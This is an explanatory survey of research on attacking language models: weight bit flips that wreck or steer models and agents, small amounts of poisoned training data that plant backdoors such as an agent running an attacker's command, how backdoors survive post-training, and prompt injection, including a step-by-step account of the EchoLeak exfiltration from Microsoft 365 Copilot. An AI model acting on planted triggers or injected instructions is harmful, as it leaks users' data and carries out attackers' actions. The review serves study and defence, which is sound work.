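An enormous weight is easy to spot. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), researchers corrupted some values in a copy of a model with 27 billion parameters and asked the original to repair it. The original model calculated the ratio of the largest weight to the median weight in each of many matrices. The ratio was 1,397 in the damaged matrix and at most about 162 in the others.

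*SBFA* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2025) studies flips that would pass a check of this sort. It allows a flip only if the changed weight stays between the smallest and largest weights already in its layer. In a layer whose weights run from −1 to 1, for example, a flip may change 0.5 to −0.5 but not to 32,768. The paper assumes an attacker with full access to the model's weights and reports no flips in real memory.

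One such flip was still enough to ruin all seven language models tested, which had between 1.7 and 14 billion parameters. With BF16 weights, accuracy fell to zero both on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and on a test of whether a film review is positive. Guessing would score 25% and 50%, so the models had presumably stopped producing valid answers. Flips chosen using MMLU also reduced accuracy on other tasks. In two models, accuracy fell to zero on grade-school arithmetic, and from about 80% to 32% and 41% on a science test.

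Critical bits are rare, but each model has more than one. Depending on the model and the test, Guo and colleagues found between 7 and 62 bits in BF16 models that could each push accuracy below chance with a single flip. They evaluated only a short list of candidates, so the true numbers are probably higher. Larger models were not clearly safer. The 14-billion-parameter model had 40 known critical bits for the exam, while a smaller model from the same family had 15. When the researchers limited the attack to weights stored as 8-bit integers, one flip was enough in 11 of 14 tests. They measured each result on 100 questions and reported the best of three runs, so these figures reflect what an attacker can achieve with some persistence.

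*Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* (Wang, Larson and colleagues, November 2026) reports more mixed results. The study used each of five published methods to pick 64 bits in each of three language models, then simulated flipping those bits one at a time in the models' 8-bit weights. In Mistral-7B, the number of bits that at least halved the exam score when flipped was 1, 1, 12, 44 or 62, depending on the method. In Gemma-2-2B, four methods found no such bits and the fifth found three.

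For the third model, Llama-2-7B, one method chose 61 bits that each raised perplexity above 1,000 when flipped, but only one of that method's bits halved the model's exam score. The model originally scored only 47% on the four-option questions, so even a flip that reduced it to guessing, at 25%, would not have halved its score. Some flips that look mild on this measure may therefore have done about as much damage as the exam could measure.

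A low count can mean that the model is robust or that the method searched badly, and the experiment cannot fully distinguish these explanations. Gemma-2-2B does seem more robust than the others, since five different methods mostly failed on it. But a claim that a model is safe from single flips covers every bit in it, including those that no existing method would pick.

Wang and colleagues also flipped the same bit positions in models that combine images and text, which developers often build on a public language model. They did this without looking at the combined models' weights. All 64 bits from the most damaging method for Llama-2 at least halved the accuracy of the models built on it. An attacker may therefore be able to find damaging bits in a public model and use them to attack a private model built on it.

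### Chosen flips and random flips

Neural networks can tolerate a lot of random damage. In *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2025) flipped the signs of randomly chosen weights in 48 image models. For many of the models, even 100,000 flips did not consistently reduce accuracy. But flipping two chosen signs removed 99.8% of ResNet-50's accuracy. Two chosen flips in Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, a language model with about 30 billion parameters, reduced its score on a reasoning test from 78% to 0%. The attack requires write access to the stored weights but no training data. The researchers made the changes in software.

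Another experiment seems to contradict the first half of this. In *FlipVLA*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) flipped 68 random bits in a model that controls a robot, and the robot then failed every task.

The likely explanation is the number format. Galil and colleagues flipped only sign bits, which leave a weight's size unchanged. Zhao and colleagues flipped bits in BF16 weights, and if any of the 16 positions was equally likely, the chance that all 68 flips missed the top exponent bit was

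(15/16)⁶⁸ ≈ 0.012.

So there was almost a 99% chance that at least one weight became extremely large. Random flips are fairly harmless if they land only on sign or fraction bits, but a few dozen flips at random positions in a floating-point model will probably include a harmful one.

Random flips can therefore ruin a model, but there is no evidence that they can make it do what an attacker wants. All the results on steering a model come from deliberately chosen flips.

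### Steering a model's answers

In *TFL* (2026), Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan made three language models give wrong answers that the attacker chooses to two questions, about the first president of the United States and the world's highest mountain. This took 3 to 14 bit flips, depending on the model and the number format.

Llama 3.1 8B probably lost a good deal of unrelated knowledge to the targeted flips, although Guo and colleagues describe the side effects as minor. With 8-bit weights, the model scored 36% on a trivia test after the attack, compared with 61% after a different attack that used 50 flips. Arithmetic held up better, at 65%.

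Less plausible false answers took more flips. Qwen3-8B needed four flips to name a later president and another real mountain, but 32 to give an unrelated name and an invented mountain, and the 32 flips did more damage to its other abilities. The unmodified model already gave the plausible answers a much higher probability, so it needed less change to produce them.

The attacker in this study knows the model's weights and runs programs on the same machine. Guo and colleagues report carrying out the flips with Rowhammer on a computer with DDR3 memory, an old and especially vulnerable type, but they don't separate results from real flips and simulated ones. The machine had 8 gigabytes of memory, and an 8-billion-parameter model with 16-bit weights needs about 16, so at least some of the accuracy figures must come from elsewhere. The safest reading is that the study simulates the model's behaviour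 and provides evidence that Rowhammer can produce the required kind of flip on old hardware.

In an earlier attack, PrisonBreak, at most 25 flips made language models comply with harmful requests that they would normally refuse. *GPUBreach* lists such jailbreaks among the attacks researchers had already carried out with Rowhammer on graphics cards. Of all the attacks on weights, this comes closest to open-ended control, because anyone who can send requests to the altered model can make a different harmful request each time. But it doesn't let that person control what the model tells other people.

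### Steering agents and robots

A wrong answer matters more when software acts on it. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Bit-flip Attacks on LLM-based Agents*, planted backdoors in simulated agents by flipping up to 50 bits in the models that ran them. They used 8-bit weights and tested six models in each of three settings:

| What the attacker wants | Where the trigger appears | Attack success rate | Same final output as the original agent |
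|---|---|---|---|
| A shopping agent picks a certain vendor | The user's request | 92.6–99.2% | 90–100% of inputs without the trigger |
| A shopping agent picks a certain vendor | Material the agent receives partway through | 22.2–94.4% | 75–95% of inputs without the trigger |
| An agent uses a certain tool or service | The input to the step that chooses a tool | 67.3–100% | 90–98% of inputs, with or without the trigger |

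The triggers in the shopping tests were ordinary product-related words, so customers would set them off without the attacker's help. The attack worked less well when the trigger appeared partway through the task. Wang and colleagues say the trigger has less influence at that stage because the text the model receives can be more than seven times as long as the user's request.

The third setting would be the hardest for a user to notice, because the agent usually reaches the same final result even though it sends its queries to the attacker's preferred service.

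The researchers assume a very capable attacker, who knows the model's weights and the agent's whole workflow and can flip any bits they choose. They report no flips in real memory. In the shopping tests, all of their own attack's figures for inputs without a trigger are multiples of 5%, which suggests that the test sets were small. The broad finding that 50 flips can plant a backdoor is more reliable than any individual percentage.

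Zhao and colleagues did something similar to *vision–language–action models*, which take camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. They flipped 68 bits in each of two such models and tested them on four sets of simulated tasks. When the trigger, a particular mug, was in view, the robots completed at most 9.9% of their tasks, compared with 75.5% to 97.2% before the attack. The researchers' measure of attack success, which also accounts for performance without the trigger, ranged from 90% to 100%.

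In scenes with no added objects, the altered models' success rates fell by at most 1.5 percentage points, so an ordinary test would be unlikely to reveal the attack. They fell by up to 6 points when other objects were present. A mug of a similar colour sometimes set off the backdoor by accident, and success rates with it in view fell to between 65% and 83%.

"Attack success" here means only that the robot fails. The attacker chooses when it fails, by putting the mug on the table, but can't choose what it does instead. This gives the attacker less control than the shopping attack does, even though a failing robot may be more dangerous than a biased shopping agent. Like Wang and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues assumed full access to the model's weights and don't report flipping bits in real memory.

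They also offer an explanation of how so few flips can make the robot react to a particular object. Before the bits were flipped, a handful of signals inside the model were already enough to tell whether the mug was in view. The 68 flips strengthened a signal of this kind and let it disturb the robot's movements, so they did not have to create a mug detector.

The altered agents also rely on existing abilities. Specifying which 50 of the 64 billion bits to flip in an 8-billion-parameter model with 8-bit weights takes about 1,600 bits of information, or roughly 200 characters of text. That is more than enough to name a trigger and a vendor, but the agent could already read a customer's request, search a shop and place an order.

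Protecting the bits that a known attack uses gives little safety. Wang and colleagues made the 100 bits most useful to their attack impossible to flip, and the attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time when the trigger was in the user's request. In the single-flip study, Guo and colleagues excluded the part of Llama 3.1 8B with the most critical bits and found 18 other critical bits in the rest of the model. Dullien's complaint about defences that block a single technique also applies here.

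### From simulated flips to real ones

GPUHammer remains the clearest demonstration of weight flips in real memory, but it needed far less than the steering attacks do. Lin and colleagues could ruin an image model by flipping the top exponent bit of a single weight, and almost any of a large number of weights would have worked. To steer an agent or a robot, an attacker must flip dozens of particular bits, each in a memory cell that can flip in the required direction. GPUHammer found eight flips in total, some from 0 to 1 and others from 1 to 0.

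That number is not a firm limit, because the researchers tested only four of the card's 192 or more memory banks. The DDR3 computer in the TFL study had more than five million bits that could flip. But nobody in these studies has flipped 50 chosen bits in the memory of a modern graphics card, so for now the agent and robot results describe what the models would do if someone managed it.

Most of the attacks also require knowing the model's weights, which anyone can download if the model is public. If a company keeps the model private, the attacker would have to steal the weights first or use a related public model, as in the work of Wang, Larson and colleagues.

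Galil and colleagues list several ways to change a bit besides Rowhammer, including malicious software with the same rights as the operating system's kernel, which could edit the weights directly. An intruder with that much access could also retrain the model elsewhere and replace the whole file, so the main reason to change only a few bits is that the alteration is harder to notice. The number of flips matters much more to an attacker who can only disturb memory from outside, because that attacker can flip only the cells that happen to be weak.

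## How little poisoned training data does it take, and does the effect last?

Training adjusts a model's weights after each batch of text, and a poisoned document influences the adjustment in the same way as any other document. The effect lasts only if training on a vast number of clean documents, and then post-training, do not erase it.

Researchers used to describe the size of a poisoning attack as a percentage of the training data, for example 0.1%. Developers train larger models on more text, so the same percentage requires more poisoned text. In a training set of 10 trillion tokens, 0.1% is 10 billion tokens, roughly the length of 100,000 novels. Larger training sets therefore protect models if an attack's success depends on the percentage of poisoned data. If it depends on the number of poisoned documents instead, larger training sets give no protection, and they give the attacker more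 places to put those documents.

### 250 documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 language models from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. The researchers trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found to use computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half as much text and on twice as much, which made eight combinations of model size and training set. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each training set, and ran every version three times with different random seeds.

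The backdoor makes the model produce gibberish when a trigger appears. To test for it, they had each model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the continuations. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the point at which the text is noticeably degraded.

With 250 documents the attack worked at every size, and by the end of training the increase was above 200. With 100 documents it didn't work. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. The largest training set had 260 billion tokens, which makes the poisoned share

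420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%.

For the 600-million-parameter model with its standard training set, the share was 0.0035%, about 22 times as high. The effect was much the same.

The experiment can't show that the required number of poisoned documents is exactly constant, because the researchers tried only three counts. The threshold could have doubled from the smallest model to the largest and still fallen between 100 and 250. Even a doubling would be far less than the increase expected if poisoning required a fixed percentage of the training data. Better evidence for a constant number is that, with 500 poisoned documents, models of every size learned the backdoor after training on about the same number of them, regardless of how much clean text they had processed in between.

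Souly and colleagues suggest that a larger training set dilutes the poison, but a larger model learns more from each example, so the two effects roughly cancel out. The attacker probably also benefits from using a trigger that doesn't appear in ordinary text. Clean documents can outnumber the poisoned ones, but the model doesn't learn from them how to respond normally when the trigger appears.

### Harder behaviours than gibberish

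Producing gibberish is about the easiest thing a model could learn to do on command, and a backdoor that triggers it only lets the attacker cause disruption. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish because they could measure it during *pretraining*, the initial training on general text, without any post-training. Matsuoka (2026) points out in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* that the result doesn't prove an attacker could plant complex harmful behaviour in a leading model.

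In one of two further experiments on other behaviours, the trigger made a model switch from English to German, which requires a coherent change in its output. The researchers took a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, a public family of models, and continued its pretraining on data that was between 0.1% and 5% poisoned. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen.

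The one exception was that the model needed more poisoned examples in total when they made up a large part of a batch. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model has to be adjusted a certain number of separate times to learn the behaviour, so extra examples within one batch help less. A real attacker's documents would be spread much more thinly, so this should rarely matter.

The other experiment concerned *fine-tuning*, a common part of post-training in which a model is trained further on a smaller set of examples. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The attack needed about the same number of poisoned examples whether there were 1,000 clean examples or 100,000. They got similar results with GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. Without the trigger, the Llama model refused as usual and did about as well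 on standard tests as a version fine-tuned on clean data.

This backdoor gives the attacker far more control, because anyone who knows the trigger can make a different harmful request each time. Planting it also requires better access, since fine-tuning data usually comes from the developer or its contractors rather than the public.

All of these results support measuring poisoned data by the number of documents rather than by percentage, and some voting schemes' guarantees against poisoning are also expressed as counts. But documents vary in length, and the number needed may depend on what the attacker wants the model to do.

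### An agent that runs an attacker's command

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether poison in the pretraining data alone could make an agent run an attacker's command on the user's computer, even after everything a developer does to build that agent. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poison.

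Every model then went through clean post-training in three stages. The first trained it on worked examples, half of them about using a computer's command line. The second used pairs of better and worse answers to train it to prefer safer ones. The third used *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempted command-line tasks and received a score for each attempt.

When the agent sees the trigger, it always runs the same planted command, which starts software that the attacker controls and can change at any time. The attacker can therefore do anything on that machine that the agent's account is permitted to do.

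The researchers tested two kinds of trigger. One kind can occur naturally in a user's own request, so the attacker doesn't have to do anything once the agent is in use. The other never occurs in ordinary text, so somebody has to put it into material that the agent reads. They gave each agent about 1,000 requests containing the trigger, and let it try each request 32 times. These are the average results of three training runs after all post-training:

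| Model size | Natural trigger, any of 32 tries | Natural trigger, single try | Inserted trigger, any of 32 tries | Inserted trigger, single try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Hu and colleagues emphasise the any-of-32 figures because a widely used agent would encounter the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That is reasonable if the attacker doesn't mind which user is affected. For a single user on a single occasion, the relevant figure is the single-try one, which is below 2% for the inserted trigger even in the largest model.

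The two measures together also show that successes cluster. If every try had the same 1.8% chance, 32 tries would produce at least one success about 44% of the time. The measured figure is 10.5%, so a minority of requests, or of training runs, must account for most of the successes. An attacker who repeats a failed request is therefore less likely to succeed than the single-try rate suggests.

The researchers searched the agents' output for the command but did not run it. An AI judge reviewed a sample of the commands and concluded that 98.5% of those produced with the natural trigger would work, as would 93.7% of those produced with the inserted one. Models trained without poison never produced the command. The poisoned models produced it in at most 0.06% of tries on comparable requests without the trigger. They also matched clean models on tests of general ability, so ordinary testing would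 not have revealed the backdoor.

### Clean post-training made the backdoor usable

In the 4-billion-parameter model with the natural trigger, the any-of-32 success rate averaged 30.2% after pretraining, but ranged from 1.3% to 85.0% across runs. It rose to 92.0% after training on the worked examples and stayed near that level after preference training (91.3%) and reinforcement learning (92.7%).

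The reason is that a model fresh from pretraining doesn't yet know the format of an agent's conversation or how to respond. The developer's clean examples taught it to answer requests with commands, and the association planted earlier could then take effect through that skill. The bit flips that steered shopping agents also relied on the model's skills, but that model already knew how to search a shop and place an order when it was corrupted, while in the poisoning experiment the developer added the skill afterward.

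### How much poison the agent attack needed

A share of 0.1% sounds small, but here it means 100 million tokens, about 240 times as much poison as in the 250-document result. Hu and colleagues also tried smaller amounts in the 4-billion-parameter model with the inserted trigger, though with only one training run for each:

| Poisoned share | Approximate poisoned tokens | Any of 32 tries | Single try |
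|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 million | 20.0% | 3.96% |
| 0.01% | 10 million | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| 0.0005% | 500,000 | 1.4% | 0.07% |

So about 500,000 tokens of poison, in 2,500 documents, still had some effect. A single-try rate of 0.07% is only about 22 outputs in 32,000, but the agent produced no such outputs on the same tasks without the trigger, so the effect is probably real. The increase from 0.8% to 1.4% as the poison shrank twentyfold is almost certainly noise.

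The attack failed in all five runs that used 250 documents, with a success rate of 0% after every stage of post-training. This doesn't contradict Souly and colleagues. The documents in the agent study were much shorter, at about 200 tokens each, so 250 of them contained roughly 50,000 tokens, compared with 420,000 in the gibberish experiment. The model also had to learn a harder behaviour and keep it through post-training. But the failures mean that 250 documents can't be treated as a general threshold for poisoning a model.

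The content of the poison mattered too. With a second set of documents, written differently but used at the same 0.1% rate, the largest model's any-of-32 rate was only 3.2% for the natural trigger and 0.0% for the inserted one. Any estimate of how much poison an attack needs therefore applies to the particular documents used, and a better-written set might need less.

The claim that larger models are more vulnerable is best supported for the natural trigger, where the lowest rate among the three runs at 4 billion parameters was above the highest rate at 1.7 billion. For the inserted trigger, the ranges overlap. Single runs with 50,000 documents and the inserted trigger show no steady trend. The any-of-32 rate was 0.6% in the smallest model, 20.8% in the middle one and 0.8% in the largest. In those runs, the amount of training data was proportional to model size. In the main experiment, all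 three models were trained on the same 100 billion tokens, which is about 167 tokens per parameter for the smallest model and 25 for the largest.

### Would the poison reach the training data?

These experiments all put the poison directly into the training set. An outsider would have to get it there through the web, past the filters developers use to remove low-quality text. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated the chance that poison in comments on public web pages would reach the training set, using saved copies of pages instead of posting on real sites.

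They found signs of a comment system on 3.4% of the pages they sampled. When they replaced existing comments with test text, 71.9% of the replacements survived the conversion of the page to plain text. Of the pages that got that far, 5.5% passed the filters used for a large public training set. The overall chance is

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned ones into the training set. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting. The estimate is probably too favourable to the attacker, because their method couldn't detect protections that block automated comments, and companies may filter their data in other ways.

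The figure of 250 is also doubtful here. The test comments averaged 37.5 words, so 250 of them contain about 9,400 words, a small fraction of the 420,000 tokens that produced the original result. If the amount of text matters as well as the number of documents, the attacker would need many more comments.

Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before they train on it. In one test, rewriting removed the kind of poison that produces gibberish, so it might have stopped the 250-document attack. But about two-thirds of planted claims survived with their meaning intact.

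### Larger models that kept less

Graf and colleagues then measured what such comments do to a model. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, increasing the training data in proportion to model size, and planted a preference for one of two rival companies without using a trigger. They measured how often the model gave a higher probability to a statement favouring the chosen company than to the same statement with the names swapped. Clean models did so 51% to 57% of the time.

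The study gives the amount of poison as a percentage, but each model was trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the absolute amounts can be calculated. The table pairs models trained on similar amounts of poison, where the poison's share of the training data differs tenfold within each pair. The last column gives the shift towards the favoured company before post-training, compared with a clean model of the same size.

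| Model size | Poisoned share | Approximate poisoned tokens | Shift (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 280,000 | 11.1 |
| 150 million | 0.01% | 600,000 | 16.0 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 520,000 | 11.2 |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 |

Two of the three pairs match closely. When the share was instead fixed at 0.001%, the shift grew from 3.0 points in the smallest model to 11.2 in the largest, which saw 20 times as much poison. The amount of poison predicts the effect much better than the percentage, even for a behaviour without a trigger. This is useful support for Souly and colleagues because it comes from a different group using different models and a different kind of poison.

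At a 0.1% share of poisoned data, post-training removed most of the effect. The smallest model's shift fell from 18.6 points to 7.4, so it kept about 40% of the effect. The 709-million-parameter model kept 4%, and the largest kept 14%, or 2.6 points. Post-training removed more of the effect from the larger models than from the smallest, whereas in the agent study larger models ended up with more of it.

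The sizes of the remaining shifts are uncertain because the test used only 20 statements for each of three pairs of companies. But the general pattern also appeared with two other poison formats. With one of them, the largest model ended up 0.3 points below its clean counterpart, so no measurable effect remained.

### Can later training remove a backdoor?

Other experiments on persistence also gave mixed results. When Souly and colleagues kept training their language-switching model on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, the attack success rate slowly fell from nearly 100%. How fast it fell depended on how the poison had been mixed into the earlier data, but not in any simple way. One version's success rate fell faster than another's at first but was higher after 3,000 steps. The researchers drew no conclusion about what makes a backdoor last because they had only three versions to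 compare.

They did not test whether their backdoors survive realistic post-training, and they describe earlier evidence as inconclusive. A 2024 study by Yiming Zhang and colleagues found that backdoors that make a model output gibberish survived post-training in models of up to 7 billion parameters. *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues, found that larger models were more likely to keep a backdoor through safety training, but its backdoors were not planted during pretraining.

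Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, studied poison added during post-training. They fine-tuned four models, with between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, on 24,500 examples, of which 4,500 taught the model to refuse harmful requests. Poisoning 90 of these refusals (2%) was enough to make the model comply with more than 90% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. Preference training on clean data afterwards reduced that rate to nearly zero in all four models.

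However, the backdoor remained. When the attacker also poisoned a small part of the preference data, the success rate returned to nearly 100%. The earlier poison made this easier. In the smallest model, poisoned preferences alone reached 100% only when they made up 2% of the data, but 1% or less was enough after about 22 poisoned refusals in the previous stage. With another common method of preference training, poisoning 5% of the preferences achieved almost nothing by itself but restored a backdoor planted earlier. A developer who tests the model only after clean preference training would see a success rate near zero and could wrongly conclude that the backdoor was gone.

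In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) gave the attacker a much bigger advantage by letting them supply the whole model. The corruption is therefore not small, but the study shows how ordinary agent training affects a strong backdoor. The backdoor made the model leak secret login details when a trigger appeared in a programming task. Fine-tuning on clean programming tasks cut the backdoor's success rate from 100% to 8%, 20% and 7% in models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning then left it at 7%, 20% and 8%.

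The test used 100 inputs, so a change of one percentage point is not meaningful. The results also show no clear trend with model size, and the largest model went from solving 33.7% of its programming tasks before the attacker modified it to only about 5% by the end. The solid finding is that training on clean examples removed most of the backdoor and reinforcement learning did not remove the rest.

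### What could explain the disagreement

The most obvious difference between the agent study and the public-comments study is the trigger. A preference between two companies has no trigger, so it can affect any answer that mentions them, and ordinary training in balanced, helpful answers may counteract it. With a backdoor, clean data that never contains the trigger doesn't directly train the model to respond to the trigger differently.

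This can't be the whole explanation, because clean training did suppress the triggered backdoors studied by Sanderson et al. and Zhan et al. But in both cases, the clean data closely resembled the inputs that set off the backdoor. Preference training taught the models to refuse harmful requests, and a harmful request with a trigger added is still mostly a harmful request. Likewise, the coding agents were trained on the same kind of task in which their trigger appeared.

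In the agent study, the preference data concerned safe conversation and had little to do with running commands, and the reinforcement learning used only 200 tasks, so it is less surprising that these stages changed little. The worked examples are harder to explain this way, because half of them taught command-line use without any trigger, yet the backdoor became stronger. They apparently taught the model how to use commands without weakening what it had learned about the backdoor's command.

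The studies also measured different things. Graf and colleagues compared the probabilities of prepared statements, which can reveal a slight tendency that would seldom affect a real answer. Hu and colleagues looked for an exact command in 32 attempts. Larger models are better at producing exact commands anyway, so some of the growth with model size may reflect general ability.

Large models learn more from each example, which helps them pick up a rare association from poisoned text but may equally help them absorb the developer's clean examples. Whether size helps the attacker or the defender would then depend on whether the clean examples are relevant to the planted behaviour. This would reconcile the two studies, but nobody has tested it by planting both a preference and a triggered command in the same models and then giving those models the same post-training.

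Both studies also used models far smaller than the largest in use, up to 1.3 billion parameters in the public-comments study and 4 billion in the agent study. Companies' post-training is much more extensive than in either study. Hu and colleagues expect leading models to be at least as vulnerable as the ones they tested. Their results make that plausible for triggered commands, but the public-comments results are a good reason not to assume it for every kind of poisoning.

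### Damage to general quality

Poison can also make a model slightly worse at everything, which is a separate effect from planting a behaviour. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) studies how a model's perplexity on clean text rises with ε, the share of poison in its training data.

A simple argument suggests that a little poison should do almost no harm. Take a model with a single weight θ. Suppose its error on clean data is θ²/2, which is lowest at θ = 0, and its error on poisoned data is (θ − 1)²/2, which is lowest at θ = 1. Training on the mixture minimises

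(1 − ε) × θ²/2 + ε × (θ − 1)²/2,

and the minimum is at θ = ε. The error on clean data is then ε²/2. The poison moves the weight by an amount proportional to ε, but the error curve is flat at its lowest point, so the damage is proportional to ε². Halder and colleagues prove that this square law holds in general when the error changes smoothly with the weights and the poison rate, and the clean data has a well-defined best solution.

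Their own training runs, with models of about 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters, did not follow it. The damage was roughly proportional to a power of ε, but the exponent was not a whole number and changed with model size and during training.

Their explanation starts from data in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the useful information. Giving every extreme example full weight lets poison strongly influence the learner, but limiting their influence loses some of the information in the clean examples. The best limit depends on how much poison there is, and this dependence breaks the smoothness that the square law requires.

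In the mathematical model they solve, a number *q* describes how common extreme examples are. The chance that an example is larger than some size *u* is *u* to the power −*q*, so a smaller *q* means more extremes. If the limit is τ, the error from cutting off clean examples is proportional to τ to the power −(*q* − 1), and when data is plentiful the error from poison is proportional to ετ. Raising the limit makes one error smaller and the other larger. At the best compromise, the damage is proportional to

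ε to the power 2 − 2/*q*.

When data is scarce relative to the number of parameters, the exponent is instead *q*/(*q* + 2). Each parameter then depends on only a few clean examples, too few to outweigh a poisoned one. For *q* = 2, the exponents are 1 and 0.5. The next table sets the damage at 1% poison to 100 in each case, to show how quickly it falls as the poison becomes rarer:

| Poisoned share | Square law (exponent 2) | Plentiful data (exponent 1) | Scarce data (exponent 0.5) |
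|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.01% | 0.01 | 1 | 10 |

Removing 90% of the poison cuts the damage a hundredfold under the square law, but only about threefold in the scarce-data case. When the exponent is below 2, small amounts of poison therefore do more harm than the square law predicts. In these examples, a developer who tested a model at 1% poison and used the square law to predict the damage at 0.01% would underestimate it by a factor of 100 or 1,000.

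The exact results apply to a simplified form of linear regression. Halder and colleagues connect them to language models by hypothesizing that stopping training after a limited time acts like the limit on extreme examples.

The theory is about a model's overall quality and makes no prediction about backdoors, so its use of percentages does not conflict with the evidence that backdoors depend on the number of poisoned documents. Clean and poisoned text both affect how well the model predicts ordinary language, so their proportions matter for quality. But clean text has little effect on what the model learns about a trigger that appears only in the poisoned text. A model can also have a backdoor without any visible loss of quality. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models in the agent study averaged 58.5% on general tests, compared with 58.3% for the clean model.

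## How can one injected instruction take over an agent pipeline?

An injected instruction relies on the model's ability to follow written instructions, which developers train on purpose because an assistant needs it to be useful. Unlike a bit flip or a poisoned document, it works without changing the model's weights.

### How a model tells instructions from data

The programmer Simon Willison named prompt injection in September 2022, by analogy with SQL injection, in which a database treats text from a user as part of a command. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the values to the database separately. This fix doesn't work for a language model, because it receives instructions and data in a single stream of tokens.

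In most early examples, people typed instructions straight into an application. In 2023, Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues described *indirect* prompt injection, where the instruction sits in material that the application fetches, such as a web page or an email. The attacker can target the application's users without ever using it. Imgrund, Wimbauer and colleagues (2026), in *False Prophets*, summarise the 2023 paper as treating the model as a computer that runs programs written in natural language. The 2023 paper listed what an attacker could do with such a computer, including fraud, theft of information and the spread of malware.

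Developers responded by training models to prioritize the developer's instructions over the user's. Models are also trained that they may use information from web pages and other tool output but should not follow instructions found there. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that the models it studied judge who is speaking mainly by how the text sounds, even when the special markers around it show otherwise.

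A model can resist an injection in two ways. It can identify the text as coming from a web page and treat it as information, whatever instructions it contains. Or it can detect that the request resembles attacks in its training data, which gives much less protection against new attacks. Ye and colleagues argue that current defences rely mostly on the second method.

In MIT Technology Review's *A fundamental flaw leaves LLMs strikingly vulnerable to attack* (2026), Ye says there is a real probability that the problem is unsolvable. The experiments show a weakness in particular models released in 2025, but they don't establish whether another way of training or building a model would remove it. In the same article, Florian Tramèr, a computer scientist at ETH Zürich, says that leading models are now much harder to inject, though perhaps not hard enough for highly sensitive uses. Gavish (2026),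 a member of Google's security staff, writes in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that indirect prompt injection is not a problem one solves and moves on from.

### From a sentence to an action

Suppose a user asks an agent to deal with the week's email, and one message contains an instruction from a stranger:

1. The agent reads the message, because the task requires it.
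2. Its plan changes. An agent typically chooses each step from everything in its context, so a sentence in one email can add a step or replace the goal.
3. A tool acts. The software around the model receives a well-formed request and carries it out with the user's access rights. Computer scientists call a program that someone tricks into misusing its authority in this way a *confused deputy*.
4. The agent saves the result or passes it on. Whoever reads it next, a person or another agent, sees the work of a trusted assistant.

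The stranger's message is the exploit primitive, and the later steps escalate the attacker's control. As with the corrupted page table, the attacker mostly uses capabilities the system already had. The user connected the mailbox and granted the access rights, and the model can use them.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their organisation's material. It first searches places such as the employee's mailbox, stored files and chat history, and adds relevant passages to the model's context. Only employees can use Copilot, but anyone can put text in a place it searches by emailing an employee.

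*Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes a flaw in Copilot that could let an outsider steal data. Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, discovered the flaw and named it EchoLeak. The attacker sends an employee an email containing instructions. When the employee later asks Copilot an ordinary work question, its search retrieves the email alongside confidential material. The model then follows the email's instructions and applies them to whatever else is in its context.

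At that point the secret is only in the employee's chat window. To get it out, the researchers first considered a link that the employee would have to click. They then found that they could make Copilot include an image in its answer, which the browser would fetch automatically when it displayed the page. The browser's request carried the data to a Microsoft service that the browser was allowed to contact, and that service passed it on to the attacker. The attack is called *zero-click* because the employee only had to use Copilot normally.

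Microsoft used a classifier to look for injected instructions, a filter to remove links to outside sites, and restrictions on where the browser could load images from on the Copilot page. Each defence blocked one technique, and the researchers found a way around all three. An email carrying injected instructions is hard to detect because ordinary office email is also full of instructions to the reader.

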